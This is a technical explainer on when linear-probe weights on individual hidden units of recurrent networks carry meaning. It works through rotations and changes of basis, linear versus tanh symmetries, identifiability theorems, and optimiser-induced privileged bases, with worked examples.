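# When probe weights on single hidden units of a recurrent network mean something

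## What a probe weight is and what a rotation does to it

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest kind, the new state depends on the old state and on the current input x_t:

h_t = φ(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)

Here W and U are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned vector, and φ is a fixed function, often tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network applies φ elementwise, meaning to each coordinate separately. Another learned matrix V, the readout, turns the state into an output, y_t = V h_t. A unit is one coordinate of h_t as the network's code stores it. A network with 650 units carries 650 unlabeled numbers forward.

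To find out what those numbers encode, researchers often train a linear probe. They run the trained network over many sequences, record the hidden states, and fit a linear model that predicts some property from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The probe computes a weighted sum, w·h = w_1h_1 + … + w_dh_d, usually with an intercept, so each unit has one weight. A weight much larger than the rest does not by itself show that the network stores the property in that unit.

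*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) introduced the name "diagnostic classifiers" for simple classifiers trained on hidden states. Other researchers had already trained such probes, but Hupkes and colleagues used them to test specific hypotheses about what a recurrent network keeps track of, rather than which units carry the information. They trained a recurrent network of 15 units to evaluate arithmetic expressions such as "ten minus (five plus three)" and asked whether it kept a running total or a stack of intermediate results. The linear probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the intermediate results. A diagnostic classifier does well whether one unit carries the information or several carry it together, which they considered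 an advantage over inspecting units one by one. They mentioned looking at the weights only in passing, as a way to learn more.

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) looked for grammatical number in whole components of a language model. The model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a recurrent design discussed later) with two layers of 650 units. On sentences that the model handled correctly, probes of the memory cell reached a mean accuracy of 0.91 in the second layer and 0.76 in the first. This comparison between layers does not depend on the choice of axes within each layer.

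Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) moved from analyzing layers to analyzing individual units in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, which studied LSTM translation and language models. They chose a linear classifier because "the learned weights can be queried directly" for each unit's importance, and ranked units by absolute weight. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) uses the same kind of ranking.

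Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, raised two objections. A good classifier can score well on a bad ranking, so its accuracy is poor evidence for the ranking. And the model may not use the information that a probe can extract. In multilingual BERT, a non-recurrent language model with 768 units per layer, they ranked units by how much their average activations differed between classes. The top units in that ranking mattered more to the model's predictions than the top units in either of the two probe-based rankings. But in both objections they took the unit axes as given, which is not obviously justified.

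### How the weights change with the axes

Suppose someone describes the same hidden states in new coordinates, h′ = Th, where T is any invertible matrix. The old probe has an exact counterpart in the new coordinates, with weights w′ = T^{-T}w, where T^{-T} is the transpose of the inverse of T. Every prediction stays the same, because

w′·h′ = wᵀT⁻¹Th = w·h.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) states the general rule that composing the old probe with the inverse of the coordinate change gives a new probe that assigns each input the same score.

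A rotation is the special case where T is an orthogonal matrix Q, which mixes units but preserves lengths and angles. The inverse of Q is its transpose, so T^{-T} = Q. The weights therefore rotate exactly as the states do, so w′ = Qw.

A probe on two units with weights (1, 0) is as localised as a probe can be. Rotating by 45 degrees changes the weights to (0.71, 0.71) and the state (3, 1) to (1.41, 2.83). The probe predicted 3 for this state before the rotation, and it still does, since 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83 is 3 up to rounding. So "the information sits in unit 1" and "the information is spread evenly over two units" can describe the same probe. Conversely, for any weight vector, however diffuse, some rotation puts all of its length on a single axis. Concentration depends on both the probe and the choice of axes, so it is informative about the network only if some property of the network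 justifies choosing those axes.

The readout gives no reason to treat the hidden state's axes as special. Lee and Kondor prove that if two networks with linear readouts produce identical scores on the same inputs, an invertible linear map connects their final hidden states, provided the states span the whole space and the readouts have full rank. They conclude that restricting attention to one trained network does not make its coordinates intrinsic to what it represents. But in a recurrent network, V reads out the hidden state and W also feeds it back through φ at the next step. If the axes matter to the computation, it must be because of this feedback.

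Before turning to φ, it is worth checking that the probe doesn't bring in a preference of its own. A common choice is the ridge probe, which minimises squared error plus λ times the sum of squared weights (the L2 penalty). Stack the recorded states as the rows of a matrix H and the target values in a vector y. Leaving the intercept aside, the solution is

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy.

If we rotate every state, H becomes HQᵀ. Then HᵀH becomes QHᵀHQᵀ, while λI stays put, since QλIQᵀ = λI. The new solution is

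w′ = (Q(HᵀH + λI)Qᵀ)⁻¹QHᵀy = Q(HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy = Qw.

Rotating the hidden states rotates the ridge weights in the same way and leaves the predictions unchanged. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proves the same for logistic regression with an L2 penalty. The result requires that units not be rescaled individually beforehand, because that rescaling depends on the choice of axes. It also does not hold for an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of absolute weights and so favours a few large ones. Dalvi and colleagues used a mixture of the two penalties, so some of the concentration in their weights could in principle come from the probe.

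So if a ridge probe on raw states puts most of its weight on one unit, the cause lies in the recorded states and the labels. Diffuse ridge weights from a small sample, however, are poor evidence that the network spreads the property across many units. Ng shows that any rotationally invariant method can need a number of training examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs, even when only one input determines the answer. In his simulations with 100 examples and one relevant input, the L2 classifier's error rose quickly towards chance as he added irrelevant inputs, up to 1,000 in total.

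### Three things people call rotating the hidden space

Much of the confusion about whether units mean anything comes from using one phrase for three different operations: rotating the recordings, rotating the whole network, and rotating only the weights.

In the last few paragraphs, the rotation was applied to the recordings. The analyst multiplies the saved states by Q and leaves the network alone, so the network's outputs cannot change. Any measurement taken coordinate by coordinate can change, which makes the rotation useful as a control. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports a similar comparison for Pythia-1B, a transformer (the non-recurrent design behind most language models). It compares probes on the model's own neurons with probes on the same activations multiplied by a random matrix, which scrambles the axes much as a rotation does. In the early layers, the probes on the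 original neurons generally reached a lower loss. A linear probe with access to every coordinate could undo the scrambling, so the gap presumably reflects how much information a small number of coordinates hold.

Rotating the whole network means rewriting every part of it in the new coordinates: W becomes QWQᵀ, U becomes QU, b becomes Qb, V becomes VQᵀ, and the nonlinearity becomes φ′(z) = Qφ(Qᵀz). The new state is then Qh_t at every step, and the outputs are exactly the old ones. This works for any φ whatever. The catch is that φ′ is generally no longer elementwise. For tanh and the 45-degree rotation, the first coordinate of φ′(z) is

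0.71 × [tanh(0.71(z_1 + z_2)) − tanh(0.71(z_2 − z_1))],

which depends on both inputs. The result is the same computation in different notation, and no ordinary tanh network has that form.

Rotating only the weights applies the same changes to W, U, b and V but leaves φ acting on each unit separately, as the architecture requires. The network then computes the same function only if φ(Qz) = Qφ(z) for every z that can arise. Suppose φ is tanh, Q rotates by 45 degrees and z = (2, 0). Applying tanh before rotating gives (0.68, 0.68), while rotating first gives (0.89, 0.89). When the adjusted readout rotates (0.89, 0.89) back, the first coordinate is 1.26 instead of the original network's 0.96, and no tanh unit can produce a value that large. The error then feeds into the next step.

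Some rotations leave the network's input-output function unchanged. Swapping two units is one example, because tanh acts on every unit in the same way. A symmetry is a change of weights that keeps the architecture and leaves the input-output function exactly as it was. We can tell whether an architecture singles out the unit axes by checking which rotations are symmetries. In a linear network, all of them are. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, illustrate this with a two-layer linear network, where W_2O⁻¹OW_1x equals W_2W_1x for any orthogonal O, so a given neuron could stand for any feature. Some nonlinear networks are also designed to have rotational symmetries. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation* (2026) describes recurrent networks with a radial nonlinearity, in which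 applying certain rotations to the hidden state at one step rotates the next state in the same way.

A plain tanh network belongs in neither group. It lacks an LSTM's gates, which are numbers that multiply each unit's value separately, but its hidden space still can't be rotated freely because tanh also acts on each unit separately. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, says that tanh recurrent networks do not admit arbitrary orthogonal changes of basis as exact symmetries. His method uses rotated coordinates without assuming such a symmetry. He writes the trained recurrent matrix in a rotated basis, deletes selected entries there, and converts the matrix back to the original units before running the network.

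Brown and colleagues found that retraining could not repair the damage from rotating only the weights of an image classifier, a convolutional network with 92% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They multiplied a layer's values by a random orthogonal matrix just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, retrained everything after it, and then moved on to the next layer. Error rose about as much as if they had left the frozen layers at random weights. This was a feedforward network, so the result is evidence about elementwise nonlinearities rather than recurrence. But a recurrent network passes its state through the nonlinearity at every step, so there is little reason to expect it to tolerate rotation better.

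*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) rotates the hidden layer of a small network after its ReLU, the elementwise function that sets negative numbers to zero. The rotation does no harm, because the next layer's weights absorb it to machine precision. Some of the rotated values can be negative, so they are no longer outputs of a ReLU, and the extra matrix has in effect become part of the nonlinearity. In the terms used here, this rotates the whole network, which was bound to work, so the result only appears to contradict the account above.

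### A privileged basis does not put features on units

A privileged basis is a set of axes that a network's operations or training single out from all the rotated alternatives. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a language model's input, as an example without one. Applying a random invertible matrix to the embeddings and undoing it in the weights that follow gives an identical model with completely different coordinates, so studying single coordinates is pointless. The paper contrasts this with layers that have an activation function, which removes this freedom and may encourage features to line up with units.

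A feature is unit-aligned if it lies along one unit or a few. Elhage and colleagues say that a privileged basis does not guarantee this alignment, and is only a minimal condition for the question of alignment to make sense. Superposition can work against alignment, because a network that represents more features than it has dimensions cannot give each feature its own unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes elementwise nonlinearities as making individual axes meaningful. This is fine in the sense that the axes matter to the computation, but too strong if it is taken to mean that each axis has a meaning. What the axes represent also differs between training runs. Brown and colleagues compared networks trained from different random starting points and found that they did not converge on a common basis, even after the best reordering of neurons.

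Training can also favour axes that the architecture leaves free. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to. After removing a small axis-dependence from the normalisation step, they rotated every matrix that touches this vector. The loss barely changed, so by this test the axes are arbitrary. Yet a few coordinates of the vector had extreme values, and this pattern disappeared when they rotated the recorded activations. They tentatively attributed it to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each weight's update separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that similar tuning recurs along single coordinates of this vector in independently trained language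 models, and adds that a privileged axis need not respond to just one thing.

The symmetry test determines what the architecture allows, but you have to examine the trained network to see how it represents a variable. In a tanh network with two units, tanh fixes the axes, but the network can still represent a variable along the diagonal between them. A probe for that variable would then have weights (0.71, 0.71), even without any rotation.

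## Linear recurrent networks, where any basis will do

A recurrent network is linear if φ is the identity, so that h_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t and y_t = V h_t. (The bias b adds nothing of interest here.) With no elementwise function in the way, rotating the weights is harmless, and so are many changes other than rotations. Take any invertible matrix T and replace W by TWT⁻¹, U by TU and V by VT⁻¹. If the hidden state starts at zero, the original network's output is

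y_t = VUx_t + VWUx_{t-1} + VW²Ux_{t-2} + …

In the new network, every T⁻¹ in this sum is followed by a T, and the two cancel. For example, the second term becomes VT⁻¹ · TWT⁻¹ · TU, which equals VWU. The two networks therefore produce the same outputs on every input sequence.

Generically, two linear networks that agree on every sequence differ only by an invertible change of state variables, and every such change preserves the outputs. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, by Albertini and Sontag, states this classical result for continuous time. The exceptions are systems with a direction in the state that the inputs cannot reach or that never affects the outputs. A system without such directions is called minimal. For tanh networks, Albertini and Sontag prove that the only allowed changes are reorderings and sign flips of units.

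In discrete time, two networks that always give the same outputs for the same inputs share the matrices VU, VWU, VW²U and so on. Stacking V, VW, VW², … gives a tall matrix O, and placing U, WU, W²U, … side by side gives a wide matrix R. Every block of OR is one of the shared matrices, so OR is the same for both networks. In a minimal network, O has full column rank and R has full row rank, and two such factorisations of the same matrix differ by a single invertible matrix T. The networks also share OWR, so their recurrent matrices differ by the same T.

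The input-output behavior of a linear network contains no information about which unit represents which property. A network that isn't minimal is worse for probing, because a probe can find a property in a direction of the hidden state that has no effect on any output.

### A memory with two decay rates

An example network has two hidden units, one input and one output. At each step, unit 1 keeps 0.9 of its value, unit 2 keeps 0.5, and both add the input. The output is the sum of the two units. W is then diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.5, and all entries of U and V are 1. A probe for the slowly fading variable has weights (1, 0), so it would be natural to call unit 1 the network's long-term memory.

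Rotating by 45 degrees turns W into [[0.7, 0.2], [0.2, 0.7]], so each unit now keeps 0.7 of its own value and receives 0.2 of the other's. U and V both become (0, 1.41), which means that the input enters only unit 2 and the output depends directly only on unit 2. The probe's weights become (0.71, 0.71). Here is what happens in both networks after a single input of 1 followed by zeros:

| Step | Original state | Rotated state | Output of both | Probe's prediction in both |
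|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.28, 0.99) | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | (0.81, 0.25) | (0.40, 0.75) | 1.06 | 0.81 |

Someone inspecting the first network would report a slow unit and a fast unit. In the second, they would report one unit that handles all the input and output, and another that only exchanges values with it. Both reports accurately describe the stored numbers, but the two networks give identical outputs for the same inputs.

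The rotation does not change the decay rates. An eigenvector of W is a direction that W only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor. The rotated matrix takes (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9) and (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5), so these two directions in the hidden space, the network's modes, decay at rates 0.9 and 0.5, although no single unit decays at either rate. Any invertible T preserves the eigenvalues and moves a mode v to Tv. One of the network's memories therefore loses a tenth of its content per step in any basis, but whether that memory sits in unit 1 depends on the basis.

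Even when a mode lies along a single unit, the probe weights may not show it. Let T be [[1, 1], [0, 1]], so that the new unit 1 stores the sum of the old units and unit 2 is unchanged. The recurrent matrix becomes [[0.9, −0.4], [0, 0.5]], and the slow mode lies along unit 1. But the probe for the slow variable has weights (1, −1), because it has to subtract unit 2 to remove the fast variable from unit 1. Unit 2 therefore gets a weight equal in magnitude to unit 1's, even though it holds none of the slow variable. This can't happen in the rotated example, because rotation keeps the two modes at right angles.

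Since the modes survive a change of basis, they can serve as the axes. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) uses them this way for efficiency, rewriting dense linear recurrences with a diagonal recurrent matrix. This matrix is generally complex, because a decaying oscillation corresponds to a pair of complex eigenvalues. The rewriting does not reduce expressive power.

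Linear recurrences are also useful in practice. When Orvieto and colleagues removed the tanh from the recurrence and kept nonlinear layers between the recurrent ones, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 50.4% on ListOps, a test with nested list operations, and from 69.9% to 72.2% on images presented pixel by pixel.

The dense and diagonal forms can compute the same functions, but they don't train equally well. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024) show in *Recurrent neural networks* that as a linear network's memory gets longer, its state becomes extremely sensitive to small changes in the eigenvalues. Nearly every entry of a dense matrix affects every eigenvalue, so this sensitivity spreads over all the entries, while in the diagonal form it is confined to the eigenvalues. An architecture that permits only diagonal matrices also rules out most choices of T, so its axes are no longer arbitrary, which will matter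 for the gated linear layers in current language models.

### A network built for changing basis

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, designed a language model that exploits the freedom to change basis. Each possible input symbol x has its own matrix W_x and bias b_x, and the update is

h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}

with no nonlinearity at all. An ordinary linear readout followed by a softmax turns the state into probabilities for the next character. The network is more powerful than a plain linear one because the input chooses the matrix. A change of basis still works as long as the same T is applied to all the matrices, the biases and the readout. One thing is lost, though: each W_x has its own eigenvectors, so there is usually no single set of modes that would serve as axes for the whole network.

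On Text8, which is Wikipedia text reduced to a 27-character alphabet, the largest version reached 1.58 bits per character (lower is better), against 1.59 for both an LSTM and a standard recurrent network with the same parameter limit. A fully linear network without the switching reached only 3.1, so switching accounts for most of the performance. But the design trailed the other architectures at the smallest size, and on the Billion Word Benchmark its best score was 1.36, against 1.1 for an LSTM of similar size.

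Foerster and colleagues analyzed the 216-unit Text8 model in a basis that splits the hidden space into two parts. One is the 27-dimensional space spanned by the rows of the readout matrix. The other is the remaining 189 dimensions, which have no effect on the current prediction but can affect later ones.

The split made the biases easier to interpret. The length of a character's bias vector correlated strongly with how common the character is, and nearly all of this correlation came from the 189 dimensions that the readout ignores. The grouping of vowels and consonants showed up in the 27 readout dimensions. A change of basis T that isn't a rotation changes lengths without changing the network's function, so another network with identical outputs might not show the same correlation between length and frequency.

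In Foerster and colleagues' second task, a 35-unit network read a stream of round and square brackets and had to output the nesting depth of each kind, from 0 to 5, one step late. They used linear regression to look for a basis in which the states and matrices would be mostly zeros. In the one they found, every hidden state has exactly four active coordinates. Two give the current depths, and two give the depths at the previous step, which the readout uses. The matrix for an opening square bracket raises the current square-bracket depth by one, leaves the round-bracket depth unchanged, and copies both old depths into the readout coordinates. The remaining 11 of the 35 dimensions have no noticeable effect.

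In that basis, a probe for "the square-bracket depth is 3" needs only one nonzero weight, because the researchers searched for axes that would make this possible. The same probe on the 35 stored units would make identical predictions, using whatever weights the change of basis gave.

### Axes that training singles out

Training ends at one of the many sets of weights that compute the same function, and the optimiser may be biased towards some axes even though the architecture isn't.

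Plain gradient descent isn't biased toward any particular rotation of the hidden units. If a linear network starts from rotated weights, its gradients and updates rotate in the same way, so training ends at a rotated copy of the same solution. With Gaussian random starting weights, every rotated copy of a given start is equally likely. The argument depends on rotations preserving lengths, so it doesn't cover every T. Gradient descent can still be biased toward certain unit scales, even where rescaling would leave the function unchanged.

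Adam behaves differently because it divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. The estimate uses squared gradients, and squaring coordinates before a rotation gives a different result from squaring them after. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, points out that Adam is still equivariant under signed permutations, because squaring removes signs and gives the same result before or after reordering. These are the same changes that tanh permits.

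Singh tested the effect with what he calls twins, two copies of a small transformer that compute the same function but have query and key matrices rotated relative to each other. These matrices affect the attention scores only through their product. He trained both copies on the same data in the same order. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the twins remained equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%, so they had reached different solutions rather than the same solution in different coordinates. The twins remained equivalent under a version of Adam with one shared scaling factor for all weights.

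That result shows that Adam depends on the axes, but not that it aligns anything with them. The evidence for alignment comes from the transformer residual stream, the running vector that the layers share. Tim Dettmers had reported that a few of its coordinates take extreme values in large models, and Elhage and colleagues reproduced this in their own model to look for the cause. They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is about 3 when a vector's entries look like draws from a normal distribution and higher when a few entries dominate. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the trained model, compared with almost exactly 3 in the rotated recordings.

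Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values appeared in the coordinates where the layers compute and vanished from the stream. With a different rotation at each point, they almost disappeared everywhere. Both models learned as well as the original, so the transformer doesn't need these special axes. Elhage and colleagues took these results as strong evidence against rounding error as the cause. That left the Adam optimizer as the main suspected cause, though they had not trained a model without it.

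In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is good evidence for that model. They call the result conclusive, but they tested only one small model on one dataset, and a coordinate with huge values doesn't necessarily have a clear meaning.

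An optimiser that depends on the axes does not necessarily align the network's coordinate frame with its units. In *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) trained 16-layer networks with Adam. They found that when the layers were linear, 38–86% of the size of Adam's updates lay along directions that leave the function unchanged. The layers' coordinate frames drifted relative to one another, and an elementwise nonlinearity stopped the drift. A recurrent network reuses one W at every step, so it has no separate frames to drift apart, but its single frame could still drift without aligning with the units.

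Guda (2026) describes another kind of privilege in transformers, organised around the direction of the token the model is about to predict. This direction changes with the prediction, so it gives no reason to trust the weight on a fixed unit. Guda did not test Adam's role.

None of these experiments on optimisers and special axes used a recurrent network. Singh's argument about squaring also applies to a linear recurrence, so Adam very likely depends on the unit axes there, but whether it aligns features with them seems to be an open question. The closest recurrent evidence comes from Mamba, a family of recurrent language models. *Mamba-PTQ* (2024) reports that some channels have values more than six standard deviations from the layer's mean, and that setting these channels to zero cut average accuracy by 12.61% in one model and 17.49% in another. But Mamba's recurrence works on each channel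 separately, so its architecture could favour those axes with any optimiser. A cleaner test would train dense linear recurrent networks with Adam and with SGD, from several random starts, and check whether only the Adam-trained networks have probe weights more concentrated on the stored units than on randomly rotated ones.

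## Tanh networks, where only reordering and sign flips are free

Putting tanh back into the recurrence removes almost all the freedom a linear network has. A single hidden unit with one input, one output and no recurrence shows why. Its output is y = v tanh(ux). If another network with weights u′ and v′ gives the same output for every x, the derivatives of the two functions at x = 0 must also agree. The first derivatives give vu = v′u′. The third derivative of tanh at zero is −2, so the third derivatives give vu³ = v′u′³. If vu isn't zero, dividing the second equation by the first gives u² = u′². So either the two networks have the same weights, or both weights have changed sign, which leaves the output unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

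A linear unit's third derivative is zero, and its output depends only on the product vu. For example, u = 1 and v = 2 give the same outputs as u = 2 and v = 1. Albertini and Sontag use this one-unit case to motivate their general result, published in 1993.

### From one unit to a whole network

Albertini and Sontag prove that if two tanh networks have the same input-output behavior, they have the same number of units, and a matrix T connects their weights just as in the linear case. But T must now be a signed permutation, with a single 1 or −1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, rather than any invertible matrix. For n units there are 2ⁿn! signed permutations, which is 8 for two units and about 3.7 billion for ten, but none of them mixes one unit with another.

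The original theorem is for continuous time. Albertini and Sontag's *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* proves the version that fits an ordinary recurrent network starting from a zero state. The activation function must be odd (φ(−z) = −φ(z)) and have a nonzero slope at zero. It must also have infinitely many nonzero derivatives at zero, which rules out polynomials, and its slope must approach zero for very large inputs. Tanh meets all these conditions.

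The weights must also be generic. Every unit needs at least one nonzero input weight and one nonzero readout weight, no two units may have the same input weights up to sign, and the inputs must be able to push the linearised network's state in every direction. Weights that break these conditions satisfy particular polynomial equations, so randomly drawn weights almost never break them.

The first output from rest, V tanh(Ux_1), is enough to identify the units. It is a weighted sum of tanh curves, one per unit. Albertini and Sontag show that curves with different input weights (up to sign) are linearly independent, so no weighted sum of them can cancel for every input. If the sums from two networks agree everywhere, each curve in one must therefore appear in the other with the same readout weight, up to sign. This pairs the units of the two networks and fixes U and V up to reordering and sign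 flips. In a linear network, the first output depends only on the product VU, so the contributions of individual units can't be separated.

Albertini and Sontag handle W by differentiating the outputs with respect to earlier inputs, but a simpler argument works. At the second step, the old state h_1 shifts each unit's tanh curve by that unit's entry of Wh_1. Equal outputs require equal shifts. The possible states h_1 span the hidden space, so equal shifts for all of them mean equal W.

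Their equations have no bias vector b, but adding one doesn't change this argument much. With a bias, the first step from rest is a feedforward tanh network with one hidden layer and biases. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) gives an elementary proof that the function of such a network determines its weights, up to reordering and sign flips, provided the network has no redundant units. For deeper feedforward networks, Charles Fefferman proved a similar result under structural conditions. As *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) explains, he recovered the depth, layout and weights from the singularities that appear when the network's function is extended to complex numbers. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) completes the answer for feedforward tanh networks.

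Albertini and Sontag's *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* allows any starting state. It also replaces the requirement that the output read every unit directly with observability, which means that for any two different starting states, some input sequence leads to different outputs. With generic input weights, a network is observable exactly when every unit reaches the output, directly or through other units, and W and V never both send the same nonzero state to zero.

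Observability is necessary. If two starting states are indistinguishable, the network gives identical outputs from both, yet no signed permutation connects them. Without observability, a probe can also find a property that never affects the output, because the unit holding it has no path to the output. A probe can find such a property in a linear network that isn't minimal, too.

Albertini and Sontag's continuous-time theorem leaves only reorderings if the activation isn't odd. That version assumes the activation is zero at zero, so it doesn't cover the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which equals one half at zero. The logistic function is a shifted and rescaled tanh, and it keeps a version of the sign flip. Negating a logistic unit's incoming weights and bias turns its value h into 1 − h, and the biases and a readout intercept can absorb the extra 1 if the starting state changes to match.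 A probe's weight on that unit changes sign, and the probe's intercept absorbs the resulting constant.

The first of two gaps between these theorems and trained networks is that the theorems compare outputs over all real-valued inputs, whereas a language model receives tokens from a finite vocabulary. The proof doesn't apply directly to language models, and it isn't obvious how much of the conclusion still holds.

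Units can also be redundant, a case that *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) studies in feedforward networks. Two units with identical incoming weights always hold the same value after the first step, so readout weights of 3 and 1 on them give the same output as 2 and 2. A ridge probe divides its weight equally between the two units, which makes the property look less concentrated than it would with only one such unit.

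### Which matrices pass through an activation function

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, give a general test that needs only the activation function. They look for invertible matrices A that can move past it, in the sense that some invertible B satisfies

φ(Az) = Bφ(z) for every z.

The intertwiner group of an activation σ is the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. Each such A gives a symmetry of the network, because multiplying the incoming weights and bias by A and the outgoing weights by B⁻¹ leaves the outputs unchanged.

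With two units, the first row of the equation is φ(a_1z_1 + a_2z_2) = b_1φ(z_1) + b_2φ(z_2). Differentiating with respect to z_1 gives

a_1φ′(a_1z_1 + a_2z_2) = b_1φ′(z_1).

The right side doesn't depend on z_2, but if a_1 and a_2 are both nonzero, the left side does, unless φ′ is constant, which would make φ a straight line. So each row of A can have only one nonzero entry, and A can only reorder and rescale units. Godfrey and colleagues prove this for any number of units and any nonlinear activation that is differentiable at all but finitely many points.

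The remaining question, for a single unit, is which nonzero numbers λ make φ(λz) a fixed multiple of φ(z). For tanh, both functions approach 1 or −1 as z grows, so the multiple must be 1 or −1, and then λ must be as well. Godfrey and colleagues leave tanh out of their table of examples, but their theorem covers it, and *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (2026) gives the same group of signed permutations. In Godfrey and colleagues' analysis, the identity function allows every invertible matrix, the logistic function allows only permutations, and ReLU allows permutations combined with positive rescaling.

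The restriction to reordering and sign flips depends on applying tanh to each unit separately. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes radial activations, which multiply the whole vector by a number that depends only on its length. Applying any rotation before such an activation gives the same result as applying it after.

The test finds the symmetries that an activation function allows whatever the weights are. It can't rule out that two particular sets of weights happen to produce the same network behavior. Ruling that out requires Albertini and Sontag's theorems.

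Godfrey and colleagues also ran an experiment much like Brown and colleagues' on a small ReLU image classifier, with a useful control. Even after retraining, a random rotation reduced accuracy much more than a random member of the intertwiner group did. This suggests that the damage comes from mixing the units rather than from disturbing the weights in general.

In another experiment, they rotated the activations of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and counted how many of the resulting coordinates responded to a recognisable concept. The count fell as they rotated further from the original axes. When they retrained the network without the ReLU at that point, rotation no longer reduced the count. The retrained network had far fewer interpretable coordinates even before rotation, and neither network is recurrent, but the result is some evidence that an elementwise nonlinearity affects what units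 represent as well as which symmetries the network has.

### What the theorems fix about a probe weight

The function computed by a tanh network that meets the conditions determines its unit axes. Any other tanh network that computes the same function has the same units, possibly in a different order and with some signs flipped. Probes trained on the two networks' states have the same weights, up to order and sign. This holds for ridge probes and for probes with an L1 penalty, since reordering and sign flips don't change the sum of absolute weights. So the magnitude of a unit's weight doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, unlike in a linear network.

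The sign of a probe's weight on a single unit is arbitrary, because flipping the unit changes no prediction. Negating row i of U, W and b, and then column i of W and V, flips unit i. The entry W_ii changes sign twice, so it is unchanged. The unit now stores −h_i, and the probe's weight becomes −w_i. If a probe for plural subjects gives one unit a weight of +3 and another −3, it would be a mistake to call one a plural unit and the other a singular unit, because flipping the second unit makes both weights +3.

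The sign of a weight becomes meaningful when compared with the sign of another weight on the same unit. Suppose the probe for plural subjects and the readout for the word "are" both give unit i a positive weight. Flipping the unit's sign makes both weights negative, so their signs still match and the unit still raises or lowers both scores together.

Although the weights' magnitudes are fixed, they don't measure importance, because a unit that barely varies can have a large weight and contribute almost nothing. Two networks trained from different random starts also shouldn't be expected to have the same units, since they don't compute exactly the same function. Godfrey and colleagues measured how closely such networks correspond by joining the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another. When the connection could only reorder and rescale channels, the accuracy loss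 stayed below 10% at all but one layer. With an unrestricted linear connection, there was almost no loss. The units of the two networks therefore matched to a considerable extent, but far from exactly.

### Why rotation can still look almost free

A rotation that isn't an exact symmetry of a tanh network can do anything from negligible to severe damage, depending on how large the inputs to tanh are. Near zero, tanh(z) is approximately z − z³/3, and if z is small enough the cubic term hardly matters.

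When an input vector of length r reaches two tanh units, the length of the output depends on the input's direction. If the input lies along one unit's axis, the output has length tanh(r). If it lies at 45 degrees to both axes, each unit receives r/√2, and the output has length √2 tanh(r/√2). These lengths differ whenever r > 0, so rotation is not free.

| Input length | Output length along a unit axis | Output length at 45 degrees | Difference |
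|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0997 | 0.0998 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.480 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.861 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.256 | 30% |

For small inputs the relative difference is about r²/6, so halving the input cuts it to a quarter.

In a larger network, the input to each unit matters more than the length of the whole vector. A vector of length 2 spread evenly over 100 units gives each unit an input of only 0.2, and the output has length 1.97, nearly what a linear network would produce. A random rotation usually turns one diffuse vector into another. So if rotating the weights of a wide network while leaving tanh in place changes little, this may show only that the units operate close to zero.

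Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose W is the identity matrix, and the state starts with length 0.1 and receives no further input. Only tanh then changes the state, shrinking it slightly at every step. After 100 steps, its length is 0.077 if it started along a unit axis and 0.087 if it started at 45 degrees, so the difference has grown from 0.2% after one step to about 12%. Rotation may therefore affect a network that has to store information for a long time much more than its effect on a single step would suggest.

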